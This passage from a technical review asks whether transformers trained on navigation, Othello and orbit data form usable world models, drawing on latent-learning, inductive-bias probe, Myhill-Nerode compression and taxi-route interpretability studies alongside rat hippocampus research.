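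An experimenter can test the network alone by requiring an answer with no written steps. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) does this with star graphs, in which several branches lead out from a central starting point and the goal lies on one of them. The network only has to name the first place on the correct branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so it has to follow the links internally to find the one that leads to the goal. Longer branches make the task harder. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) extends this measure of difficulty to other graphs by calculating how far ahead a search must look before the first step is certain.

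Qin and colleagues also gave the models no chance to reason in writing, because they took the answer from the probabilities of the first token after the prompt. Each prompt stated two links, and models with more than about ten billion parameters could generally combine them, even when the names were random three-letter strings.

These networks must have combined the links internally, and the random names make a memorised answer unlikely. This is closer to a detour through known connections than to a shortcut computed from coordinates, which fits the finding that the models mostly stored the links separately. The route is also very short, at only two links. A network that combines links one at a time needs more layers for longer routes, unless it can write out intermediate steps.

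## Latent learning and reuse for new goals

An animal or a network meets the fourth criterion, latent learning, if it can use knowledge it gained while pursuing one goal, or none, to reach a goal that appears later. Suppose a traveller on the 4×4 grid walks from A to P every day and always passes a well at G, but is never thirsty on the way. If it later becomes thirsty and goes straight to G, it has shown latent learning.

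A latent learning test sets a new goal that the animal may be able to reach by a familiar path, whereas a shortcut test requires a new path. The traveller can reach the well using only moves it has made many times, so a table of moves and a record of what each place contains would be enough. Xu and colleagues' mice instead took a new path between two sites where they had already found food. Latent learning is therefore weaker evidence than a shortcut about the geometry an animal stores, but it tests whether the animal stores information it has no present use for.

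### Rats without a reward

In another experiment from 1930, Tolman and Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. The first group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer errors. The second never found food and went on making many errors. The third found food only from day 11, and its errors dropped sharply on day 12. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data, the third group then did as well as the first, although it had found food only once and the first group had found it eleven times.

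Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout without food and began to use it once they had a reason to. Many behaviourists held that an animal learns a response only if a reward follows it. They objected mainly that the unfed rats had also been rewarded, by getting out of the maze when they reached the end. This could have built a weak habit of taking the right turns, which the food then gave the rats a stronger motive to perform. The unfed rats' errors did fall somewhat, as this explanation predicts.

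Even if this objection is correct, the rats had learned more than they showed, but a memorised chain of turns would have been enough to reach the food, which was in the box where every run ended. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that is harder to explain in this way. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze. When they later returned hungry or thirsty, they hurried to whichever they needed. They must have learned more than a single habit, but they could have done this by remembering two routes.

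### Facts that work in only one direction

Networks don't get hungry, so Lampinen and colleagues changed the question instead. They write a training sequence as [*x*, *t*, *f*(*x*, *t*)], where *x* is an experience, *t* is a task and *f*(*x*, *t*) is the correct output. The network also learns a second task, *t*′, from other experiences. The test is whether it can perform *t*′ on *x* when *x* is no longer in the prompt. For a network that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" in that order, they predict:

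| Question | Fact in the prompt | Fact only in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Wrong |

To test this, they trained a transformer on invented facts such as "dax are fiercer than fep", which implies that fep are meeker than dax. The training data contained 20,000 facts and the reversals of all but 200. The network could recall those 200 facts in their original direction, and it could reverse a fact that was in the prompt. Yet it got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right, despite training on the other 19,800.

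A second task used 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with others. Some pairs of symbols appeared in a codebook's definition but never in a message encoded without that definition in the prompt. The network could recite the definition, and could use those pairs when the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition, it almost always failed on messages made of those pairs.

The navigation task was closest to Tolman's experiments. Agents moved through mazes of connected rooms that contained 20 objects, and saw only the 5×5 squares around them. In each maze, 15 objects served as goals during training, while the agents only passed the other five. Some agents learned by reinforcement learning in 3,072 mazes, and others learned to imitate optimal routes in 100 mazes. Both kinds of agent could reach the practised goals from new starting points but did much worse on the other five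 objects. They sometimes found these objects, but an agent can do that just by exploring. Training had also required the networks to predict or reconstruct what they saw, so they couldn't ignore the objects.

Lampinen and colleagues then added oracle retrieval, in which they chose a relevant past episode and put it in the network's context, usually among irrelevant ones. This largely solved the reversal and codebook tasks. It also helped in the mazes, though the agents still did far worse on unpractised objects than on practised ones. Reversals did not improve when all the retrieved episodes were irrelevant.

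The maze result provides little evidence about whether the agent has a map. In the imitation version, the experimenters selected episodes that began at or near the agent's current position and included the object it now had to find, so the agent could copy the old route until the object came into view. The oracle also finds the right memory, a difficult problem that Lampinen and colleagues deliberately set aside.

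### Why the prompt works when the weights do not

When "Plato taught Aristotle" is in the prompt, attention can link the words in whichever direction the question requires. A network asked who taught Aristotle can find "Aristotle" in the earlier sentence and retrieve the name before "taught". Networks learn this flexibility in training because documents often use the same fact in more than one way, and a network that can handle these different uses predicts the text better.

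Training adjusts the weights so that "Plato taught" makes "Aristotle" more probable. That adjustment doesn't have to make "Plato" more probable after "Who taught Aristotle?", because the weights don't store the sentence as a record that the network can look up by either name. Likewise, a network could learn that going east from A on the grid leads to B without learning that going west from B leads to A.

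Retrieval puts a fact from training into the network's context, where the network can reverse it, but only if it has already learned to use its context this way. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the training examples that stated a fact in both directions, the network scored only about 12% on the missing reversals, even with retrieval.

A network that can write before it answers could presumably do some of this itself. In the codebook task, it could recite the definition and then use it to encode the message. Reversals are harder because the question contains "Aristotle" but the stored fact begins with "Plato", so the network has no obvious cue for recalling it.

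The failure isn't universal either. On a more natural set of facts, a network without retrieval did fairly well when it could infer the answer from associations. For example, if eagles resemble other birds in the data, a network can conclude that they have wings. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that such cues explain some reports of networks combining facts from separate documents. They also note that generating reversed versions of the training facts can help, although someone has to guess which future questions will matter.

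### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test reuse by training the network further. Any learner with limited data must favour some ways of generalising over others, and this preference is its inductive bias. If a network has a world model, they argue, it should favour generalisations that depend on the state. Their probe works as follows:

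1. Choose a world model, which assigns a state φ(*x*) to every input *x*.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and collect 100 inputs with the labels of their states.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples and record the labels it predicts for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of labels and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

If *m*(*x*) is the label a fine-tuned copy predicts, the two scores are

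respecting state = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)),

distinguishing state = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)),

which Vafa and colleagues rescale so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the grid, a network that learns the label 1 for "A, east, south" should also give 1 to "A, south, east", because both end at F.

They applied the probe to Othello and to a "lattice", in which an agent moves along a line of up to five positions. Transformers gave these scores:

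| Network | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| Five-position lattice, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Five-position lattice, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, trained | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The trained lattice network always ranked a legal move first, but it often gave different labels to sequences that ended in the same position. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, did much better, scoring 0.78 and 0.92.

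The Othello scores are harder to interpret, because an untrained transformer did as well or better. The random labels may be part of the problem. A network that represents the board square by square would tend to give similar boards similar labels, and the probe counts this as a failure to distinguish them. Similarly, a network that stored coordinates for the grid might extend F's label to its neighbour G, while one that stored identifiers would be less likely to.

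Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on less arbitrary questions about the board, and training on Othello clearly helped. The trained transformer identified which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. On the question of which half of the board held more black discs, they scored 96.5% and 85.5%. Across architectures, networks with better probe scores tended to do better on these questions. So the probe measures something relevant to reuse, but a network with a poor score may still reuse some of what it learned about the board.

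### Orbits without gravity

The best-known result concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would make the same step. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an *R*² above 0.9999.

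They then ran the probe with labels that were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

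Finally, they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of systems, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, to describe its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). A simple method that received the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

The size of the force is a somewhat unfair target, because a planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. No network could work out the mass from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong. The test on our solar system is fairer because they scaled the forces within each orbit, which removed the effect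 of mass.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the design of the network was to blame. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so it began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe on the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and varied how many past positions the network could see:

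| Past positions available | *R*² for force | *R*² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

When given a long history, the network seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued along it, which gave the more accurate predictions. The ellipse is a compact model of the orbit, although Liu and colleagues regard this as curve-fitting rather than understanding. A network can therefore have Kepler's model of an orbit without having Newton's.

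Their Newtonian result is less surprising than it looks. If *p*ₜ is the position at time *t* and *a* is the acceleration, then for short time steps

*p*ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁ + *a*(Δ*t*)².

A network that receives only two positions has little to compute except *a*, the force per unit of mass, so accurate prediction almost guarantees that a probe can find the force. Liu and colleagues also describe the original finding as being about internal representations, but Vafa and colleagues had tested the outputs of fine-tuned networks. The reply doesn't show that a network with decodable forces would pass that test.

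### Grouping states by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that their networks grouped together states with the same legal next moves instead of using the full state. On the 4×4 grid, this would mean treating F, G, J and K alike, because all four allow every move.

Vafa and colleagues split the score for distinguishing states by whether the two states allow the same legal moves. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different ones. On the lattice, the scores were 0.63 and 0.71. All five architectures scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to write out the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

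*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces the grouping to the part of the training signal that comes directly from predicting the next token. That part favours features that affect the next move over squares that will matter only later. This may help explain why some information is missing, even though *Emergent World Representations* and its successors found a representation of the board in networks that learned the same game.

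The grouping is partial, since even boards with the same legal moves often received different labels. It can also coexist with a detailed map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports similar grouping in a transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes that still represented individual intersections.

### Representations that fine-tuning misses

These failures show that a network has no world model only if fine-tuning would use such a model when one exists. Fine-tuning might not, because it adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces error on the new examples. If the residual stream contains both the board and traces of the move history, the network can fit 100 labels using only the history.

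*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) gives the best evidence that this happens. Park trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks involving 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The network received only arbitrary city codes, but its internal activity came to resemble a map of the world. Park then used fine-tuning to add Atlantis, a set of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic.

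When the new examples concerned angles, the network could also use the Atlantis cities in the other tasks, but when they concerned distances, it could use the cities only for distances. In a further experiment with pairs of tasks, the errors in decoding the new cities' coordinates were nearly ten times larger when one of the tasks was distance. The cities' unusual location didn't cause this, because a network that had Atlantis in its training data from the start placed them normally. Fine-tuning on distances mostly failed to add the new cities to the map the network already had.

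Park's experiment added new places to a known set of tasks, whereas Vafa and colleagues set new tasks about known states. Park's experiment therefore doesn't prove that the networks Vafa and colleagues tested had an unused model, but it does show that the assumption can fail. A smaller test by Vafa and colleagues also suggests that it can. They gave three language models, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's positions and the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other points were poor. Models like these can state Newton's law on request, so a failure to apply it to unlabelled numbers is not evidence that they lack it.

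Passing such a test would be much more informative than failing it, because a network that generalised correctly from a few labels would need to use something close to the state. Failure still matters to anyone who wants to adapt the network, and it is evidence that the network lacks a cognitive map in Tolman's sense, which must be usable for new purposes.

Fine-tuning is also a poor match for the experience of the rats, which found food once and changed their behaviour the next day. Naming a new goal in the prompt without changing the weights is closer to Tolman's test. Lampinen and colleagues' maze agents did badly under those conditions, so fine-tuning can't explain their poor performance. A probe for the positions of the five unpractised objects could show whether the agents never stored those positions or stored them but couldn't use them.

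## Recognising the same place after different routes

The fifth criterion is consistency across routes. The network should predict the same possible continuations after histories that end in the same state, and different ones after histories that end in different states.

An experimenter can test this from a network's outputs alone, without choosing what to probe for or which activity to edit. The test also exposes heuristics that counting legal moves would miss. For example, a network that only reverses the last move would predict north after "A, east, south" and west after "A, south, east". Both predictions are legal, but they differ even though both walks end at F, so the network has not recognised F as the same place.

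### States defined by what can follow

The criterion has a precise basis in a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. Let *L* be the set of all legal sequences. Two histories *s*₁ and *s*₂ are equivalent if, for every continuation *x*,

*s*₁*x* ∈ *L* if and only if *s*₂*x* ∈ *L*.

Two histories belong to the same class when the same continuations are legal after both. According to the theorem, a machine with finitely many states can recognise the legal sequences exactly when there are finitely many classes, and the smallest such machine has one state per class. A world's states can therefore be defined by what can legally follow, without mentioning places. On the grid, the billions of legal walks fall into sixteen classes, one for each place.

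The theorem also guarantees that, for any two states, at least one continuation is legal from one but not the other, though that continuation may be long. For instance, the same first moves are legal from F and G, but "east, east" is legal only from F.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, define the boundary between two states as the set of shortest continuations that distinguish them. A continuation is on the boundary from F to G if it is legal from F, illegal from G, and legal from both until its last move. Both "east, east" and "north, east, east" qualify.

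"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a simplified game of Connect 4 to show how checking only single moves can mislead. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

### The compression and distinction tests

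The compression test takes two histories that end in the same state. The true boundary between them is empty, so any continuation that the network accepts after one history and rejects after the other is an error. The distinction test takes histories *s*₁ and *s*₂ that end in different states, *q*₁ and *q*₂, and compares the network's boundary with the true one:

- Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after *s*₁ and rejects after *s*₂.
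- Precision is the share of the network's own boundary that really is legal from *q*₁ and illegal from *q*₂.

A network needs to pass both tests. A network that allowed every move everywhere would score perfectly on compression, because it would never treat two histories differently, but it would score zero on distinction recall.

Transformers give every token a nonzero probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens has a probability above 1%. There are too many continuations to check them all, so they sample 30 after one history and check whether the model also accepts them after the other.

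Suppose two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner, one by going east and then south, the other by going south and then east. After the first route, the network generates 30 ways to continue to the destination, one of which begins "east, north, east". After the second route, it gives the first east in that continuation a probability of 40%, north 30%, and the second east 0.6%. The continuation fails because the last probability is too low. The pair of routes scores 1 only if all 30 continuations pass, so it scores 0 here.

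This is a severe test. If the continuations average 80 moves, about 2,400 moves in total have to clear the threshold. If errors were independent, an error rate of 3 in 10,000 would make half of all pairs fail. This severity is reasonable for testing whether a network has recovered its world exactly, but a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the network confuses half of the places.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

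Vafa and colleagues built their main example from records of real taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence lists an origin, a destination, a series of moves, each in one of eight compass directions, and an end token. They trained one network on shortest paths, another on shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

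By the usual measures, all three did very well. Their top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their routes between new pairs of places were valid. The shortest-path network found the true shortest path in 97% of cases. A linear probe could identify the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
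|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two shortest-path networks have low recall partly because of how the test is designed. A network that has learned to predict shortest paths should give almost no probability to legal detours, so it would reject much of the true boundary even if it had a perfect map. Their low compression scores are harder to explain this way, because the shortest way from a corner to a destination is the same however the taxi reached the corner.

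The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly, but it failed half of the compression pairs, in which two routes lead to the same state. Its compression score was 100% when Vafa and colleagues checked only single moves, so the disagreements appeared more than one move ahead.

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They had each network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and traced each route along the real streets. Where a network made an illegal turn, they added an invented street in that direction and chose the end point that fitted the most later moves. The random-walk network's map had streets that left an intersection heading north-west but ended to the east of it, and others that would need flyovers.

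To check whether occasional random errors could produce such a map, they took correct routes and randomly changed one turn in as many of them as the network had got wrong. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. So the network's errors were not isolated random mistakes, but they needn't have come from a bad map either. A driver with a perfect map who was wrong about which corner the car had reached would also turn where there was no street and then make turns that fit the mistaken corner, a pattern that changing single turns doesn't imitate.

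The networks also produced invalid routes when forced to take detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 75% of the random-walk network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, only 51% of its routes were valid. The shortest-path network was disrupted by far fewer detours. With random detours at 1% of turns, 69% of its routes were valid, and at 10% only 8% were.

### Othello and seating puzzles

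Two versions of Othello-GPT that had looked alike on earlier measures scored very differently on the same tests. Researchers had already successfully edited the internal board representation of the version trained on random games. That version scored 0.98 on compression, with a distinction precision of 0.99 and a recall of 1.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of its own, 97% of its games were still valid. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, with a distinction precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.27, and only 5% of its games were valid after the same kind of replacement.

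The score of zero may be slightly unfair, since the order of moves by which two strong players reached a position could help predict their next moves. The detour failures are harder to excuse, because the network could no longer follow the rules after a few unusual moves. Even the good result depends on the choice of test, since Othello transformers scored much worse on the inductive bias probe, which compares histories after fine-tuning.

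Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, which gave it a low compression score of 0.21. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the score is mainly useful as another example of a model giving correct answers but inconsistent judgements.

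### Inside the random-walk network

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their taxi networks were very far from recovering the street map of New York. Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the random-walk network, which they call TaxiGPT, and found a mostly accurate map.

The researchers found a direction in the residual stream for each intersection by taking the network's average activity when the taxi was there and subtracting its average activity overall. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they checked which intersection's average was closest to the current activity. At layer 18, this method identified 99.6% of intersections correctly on at least 90% of visits.

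To test whether the network used its encoded position to choose moves, they "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but in different directions. When the taxi reached X, they subtracted the direction representing X from the residual stream and added the one representing T. If the network used the encoded position, it should make the move that leads from T to the destination. It did so in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used random intersections. Across the map, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of the intersections they could test.

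A map must also show how places connect, so Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network represents where each street leads. In the steering test, they added an intersection's direction to otherwise averaged activity, gave the network a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In the probing test, they trained one linear probe per compass direction to predict the next intersection from the network's activity on ordinary rides. The probes were right for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections left out of the training. Some of this accuracy could come from the general layout of the city, since a move east usually leads somewhere a little further east.

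The network updates its position estimate from its own earlier estimates. When Beckmann and colleagues erased position information from past tokens, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on rides of about 30 moves. When they erased the past moves instead, accuracy was 99.0%. So the network does something like path integration, updating a running position rather than adding up the whole route again at every step.

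The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circular pattern of activity that encodes the direction of the destination. They could read that direction with a median error of 18 degrees, and when they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi travelled that way with the same median error. After they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations at least 18 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. The network therefore has separate mechanisms for staying on the streets and for choosing which street to take.

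### How overlapping directions cause illegal moves

If the network has a fairly accurate map, its illegal turns need another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of them to how the network stores intersections.

The network has directions for more than 4,500 intersections in a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, and 90% of the variation in these directions lies in 244 dimensions. The directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so they overlap, which is called superposition. On average, an intersection's direction is 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's.

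Suppose the taxi is at intersection F, and the activity along F's direction has strength *w*. Because the directions overlap, this also produces a reading for another intersection, G:

reading for G = *w* cos θ + *n*,

where θ is the angle between the two directions and *n* is the contribution of unrelated activity, or noise. G overtakes F when *n* is greater than *w*(1 − cos θ). At 48 degrees, cos θ is about 0.67. If *w* is 450, the noise has to add about 150, but if *w* falls to 244, about 80 is enough. The noise on a typical direction is around 50, and with thousands of directions, some will receive much more.

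An illegal move then comes about as follows:

1. The signal for the true intersection weakens. This tends to happen when the destination is far away or the route is an unlikely one.
2. Noise raises the readings for other intersections, and one of them overtakes the true one. Beckmann and colleagues call this a slip.
3. Later layers raise the probability of the moves that are legal at the wrong intersection.
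4. If one of those moves is illegal at the true intersection, the network may choose it.

Many slips don't lead to an illegal move, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves and found that 91% had directions closer to the average of their own group than to that of any other. So the intersection most likely to be mistaken for the true one usually allows the same moves. The typical wrong intersection shared all its legal moves with the true one when the slip was harmless, while the typical overlap was a third when the slip led to an illegal move.

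The same arrangement on the 4×4 grid would put F close to G, since both allow every move. If the traveller was at G but the network's strongest reading was F, the network's next move would still be legal. But after a move east, the traveller would be at H, while a network that updated from F would represent G and might go east again, off the grid. The taxi network usually recovers before making such an illegal move because it reads several earlier positions, most of them correct.

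So the grouping that Vafa and Chang's later work treated as a shortcoming may make this network more reliable. This grouping also seems to develop first. Early in the training of a smaller network, the activity for 98% of intersections gave the exact set of legal moves, while only 22% of intersections could be decoded reliably.

Overlap explains only some of the illegal moves. In routes between random pairs of places, a slip of this kind accounted for 25% of them. In another 24%, the true intersection still had the strongest reading, but other intersections also registered. In 29%, the position signal was so weak that the strongest reading was almost unrelated to the true intersection, which is a failure of position tracking more than a result of overlap. A further 16% came late in long routes, when a signal to abandon the route had become active. Clearing the noise from the position signal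 cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90% in all four groups, so noise contributed to each.

### What the failed tests measured

These failures were concentrated in situations that the network had rarely met. Vafa and colleagues' random pairs were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. On training-like rides, the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go in only 0.1% of positions. In the test, 5.4% of positions met this description, and they produced 57% of the departures from the map. Detours had the same effect, because the least likely legal turn nearly always led away from the destination.

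The compression test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes and could decode the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination, the compression score was 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away and 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. The network had encoded that both routes ended at the same intersection, but it made errors on the long journeys that followed.

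A good compression score can also be misleading. After only 200 training steps, a smaller network scored 0.40 on compression, although it completed 1.8% of its rides without an illegal move. It was consistent because it made the same mistakes after both routes. Distinction recall would presumably have revealed this, which is a good reason to report the tests together.

The most direct check of the position-tracking explanation was to supply the correct position. Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's direction after every move and repeated the tests:

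| Test | Before | With the position reinforced | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | about two-thirds |
| Detour rides completed | 63.1% | 71.9% | about a quarter |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | about a third |

Reinforcement helped on every test, so the rest of the network can use a clear position signal. But most of the detour and compression failures remained. Some of these have little to do with illegal moves, since the network stopped in the wrong place on about one detour ride in ten. Reinforcement also gives the network an answer that a navigator has to work out for itself, so it shows where the weakness lies but doesn't make it less serious.

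### How much of the original conclusion survives

The impossible street map drawn from the random-walk network's mistakes doesn't show that its internal map is incoherent. The internal evidence is stronger, because it includes edits that changed the taxi's next move as predicted. People who navigate a city well also have distorted mental maps of it, so even finding real distortions wouldn't show that the network had no map.

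Vafa and colleagues were right about the practical problem. A user who relied on this network in a city with many roadworks would often get lost, and could not have predicted this from the network's near-perfect record on single turns.

Their conclusion also holds up much better for the networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same internal tests on all three:

| Training routes | Intersections decoded reliably | Teleportation works in most scenes | Next intersection decoded | Error of goal compass |
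|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 26° |
| Shortest paths with altered lengths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23° |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18° |

The first column exaggerates the difference somewhat, because average directions work poorly for the shortest-path network. A trained probe located the taxi correctly 92% of the time in that network, compared with 54% for the averages. But the probe's directions were worse for teleportation, so the network apparently doesn't use its position in the form the probe reads. The shortest-path networks have a working goal compass, and they seem to navigate largely by heading in roughly the right direction along familiar kinds of route. The network that was best at its task had one of the poorest maps.

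The amount of training data can't be the whole reason, because the network trained on altered street lengths processed more tokens in total than the random-walk network, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion. Variety in the training sequences is a more likely explanation. Random walks reach and leave the same corner in many directions, so a network that predicts them gains more from treating those visits alike. The two versions of Othello-GPT differ in the same way. So do Baumgartner and colleagues' networks, where random exploration produced the more map-like representation.

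### Training a network to predict its next state

Ordinary next-token training puts little direct pressure on a transformer to summarise the past, because attention lets it look up any earlier token when needed. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add such a pressure. During training, a small extra network receives the transformer's final-layer activity *h*ₜ and the next token *x*ₜ₊₁, and predicts the activity that will follow:

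*ĥ*ₜ₊₁ = *p*(*h*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁).

Training then penalises the difference between *ĥ*ₜ₊₁ and the real *h*ₜ₊₁, as well as errors in predicting tokens. This resembles the 48-row table for the grid, in which a place and a move determine the next place. The extra network isn't needed after training.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, *h*ₜ must be a belief state, meaning it contains everything in the history that matters for the future. This follows because *h*ₜ gives the probabilities of the next token, and *h*ₜ and that token together give *h*ₜ₊₁, so repeating these steps gives the probabilities of every possible future.

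The theorem doesn't guarantee that two routes to the same corner produce the same activity. A vector that encoded the entire history would also be a belief state, because it would leave nothing out and could be updated by adding each new token. Any compression has to come from the limited size of the vector and the ease of learning simple updates, so whether it happens has to be tested by experiment.

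Teoh and colleagues trained smaller networks on the random taxi walks, and Beckmann and colleagues later ran their own tests on the same networks:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Next-latent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, Teoh and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Detour rides completed, Teoh and colleagues | 85% | 95% |
| Effective number of dimensions, Teoh and colleagues | 160 | 53 |
| Compression, Beckmann and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.56 |
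| Detour rides completed, Beckmann and colleagues | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Next intersection decoded, Beckmann and colleagues | 82% | 95% |

The gains in behaviour are modest. Teoh and colleagues used random detours, while Beckmann and colleagues used the least likely legal turns, and the new method barely helped on the latter. A simpler method that trains the network to predict several future tokens also reached 95% on random detours. The network improved most clearly in how well it represents where each street leads, which is roughly what the extra objective trains. It also made mistakes less than half as often as the ordinary network.

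Even the ordinary network in this comparison completed 85% of rides with random detours, compared with 74% for the much larger network that Vafa and colleagues had trained. It was trained on six passes through the data instead of one, so too little training may explain part of the original network's failure.

### Splitter cells

Hippocampal activity at a place often depends on the traveller's route, although this criterion treats the route as irrelevant once the traveller has arrived. In *Hippocampal neurons encode information about different types of memory episodes occurring in the same location*, Wood, Dudchenko and colleagues (2000) recorded hippocampal cells in rats that alternated between left and right turns in a modified T-maze, going up the same central stem on every trip. Two-thirds of the cells fired differently on the stem depending on whether the rat was on a left-turn or a right-turn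 trip, even after allowing for differences in speed, heading and exact position.

Researchers call these neurons splitter cells. *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal* (Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer, 2023) reviews dozens of studies, in which typically 10% to 60% of the place cells active on a shared stretch behave this way. Some fire differently depending on where the animal has come from, and others depending on where it is going next.

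A test that required identical activity after every route to a place would therefore count the rat as having no map of the stem. That would be a mistake, because the same place can correspond to different states. In an alternation task, a rat that has just turned left must turn right next, so visits to the stem after a left turn and after a right turn require different continuations and are different states by Myhill and Nerode's definition. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in their taxi tests by including the destination in the state, so two routes to the same corner had to agree only if they had the same destination.

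Task demands explain why the same neuron can be a splitter in one task and not in another, but they may not explain all splitting. Duvelle and colleagues note that splitting also occurs when the animal has no explicit task, and that the signal changes gradually over time, as a fading trace of recent experience would. Such a trace could distinguish two visits that have the same possible futures, which is a reason to compare what a network predicts after two routes, as the compression test does. There is also reason to be cautious about treating compact activity as good in itself, because an alternating rat with no trace of its last turn would have a simpler representation of the stem but would choose the wrong arm half the time.

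*Modeling flexible behavior with remapping-based hippocampal sequence learning* reproduces splitter cells in a computer model of the alternation task by giving the shared place two internal states, one for each direction the agent may have come from. The agent can then learn a different next move in each state.

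## Remapping and the separation of structure from content

The criteria so far mostly concern a single environment. The sixth is whether a system that moves to a new environment keeps what the two have in common and relearns only what differs. Researchers derived this criterion from studies of remapping in place cells and grid cells. Suppose the traveller moves to a second 4×4 grid with different things at every place. It has to learn again what is where, but a step north followed by a step south still leads back to the start.

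### Place cells and grid cells in a new room

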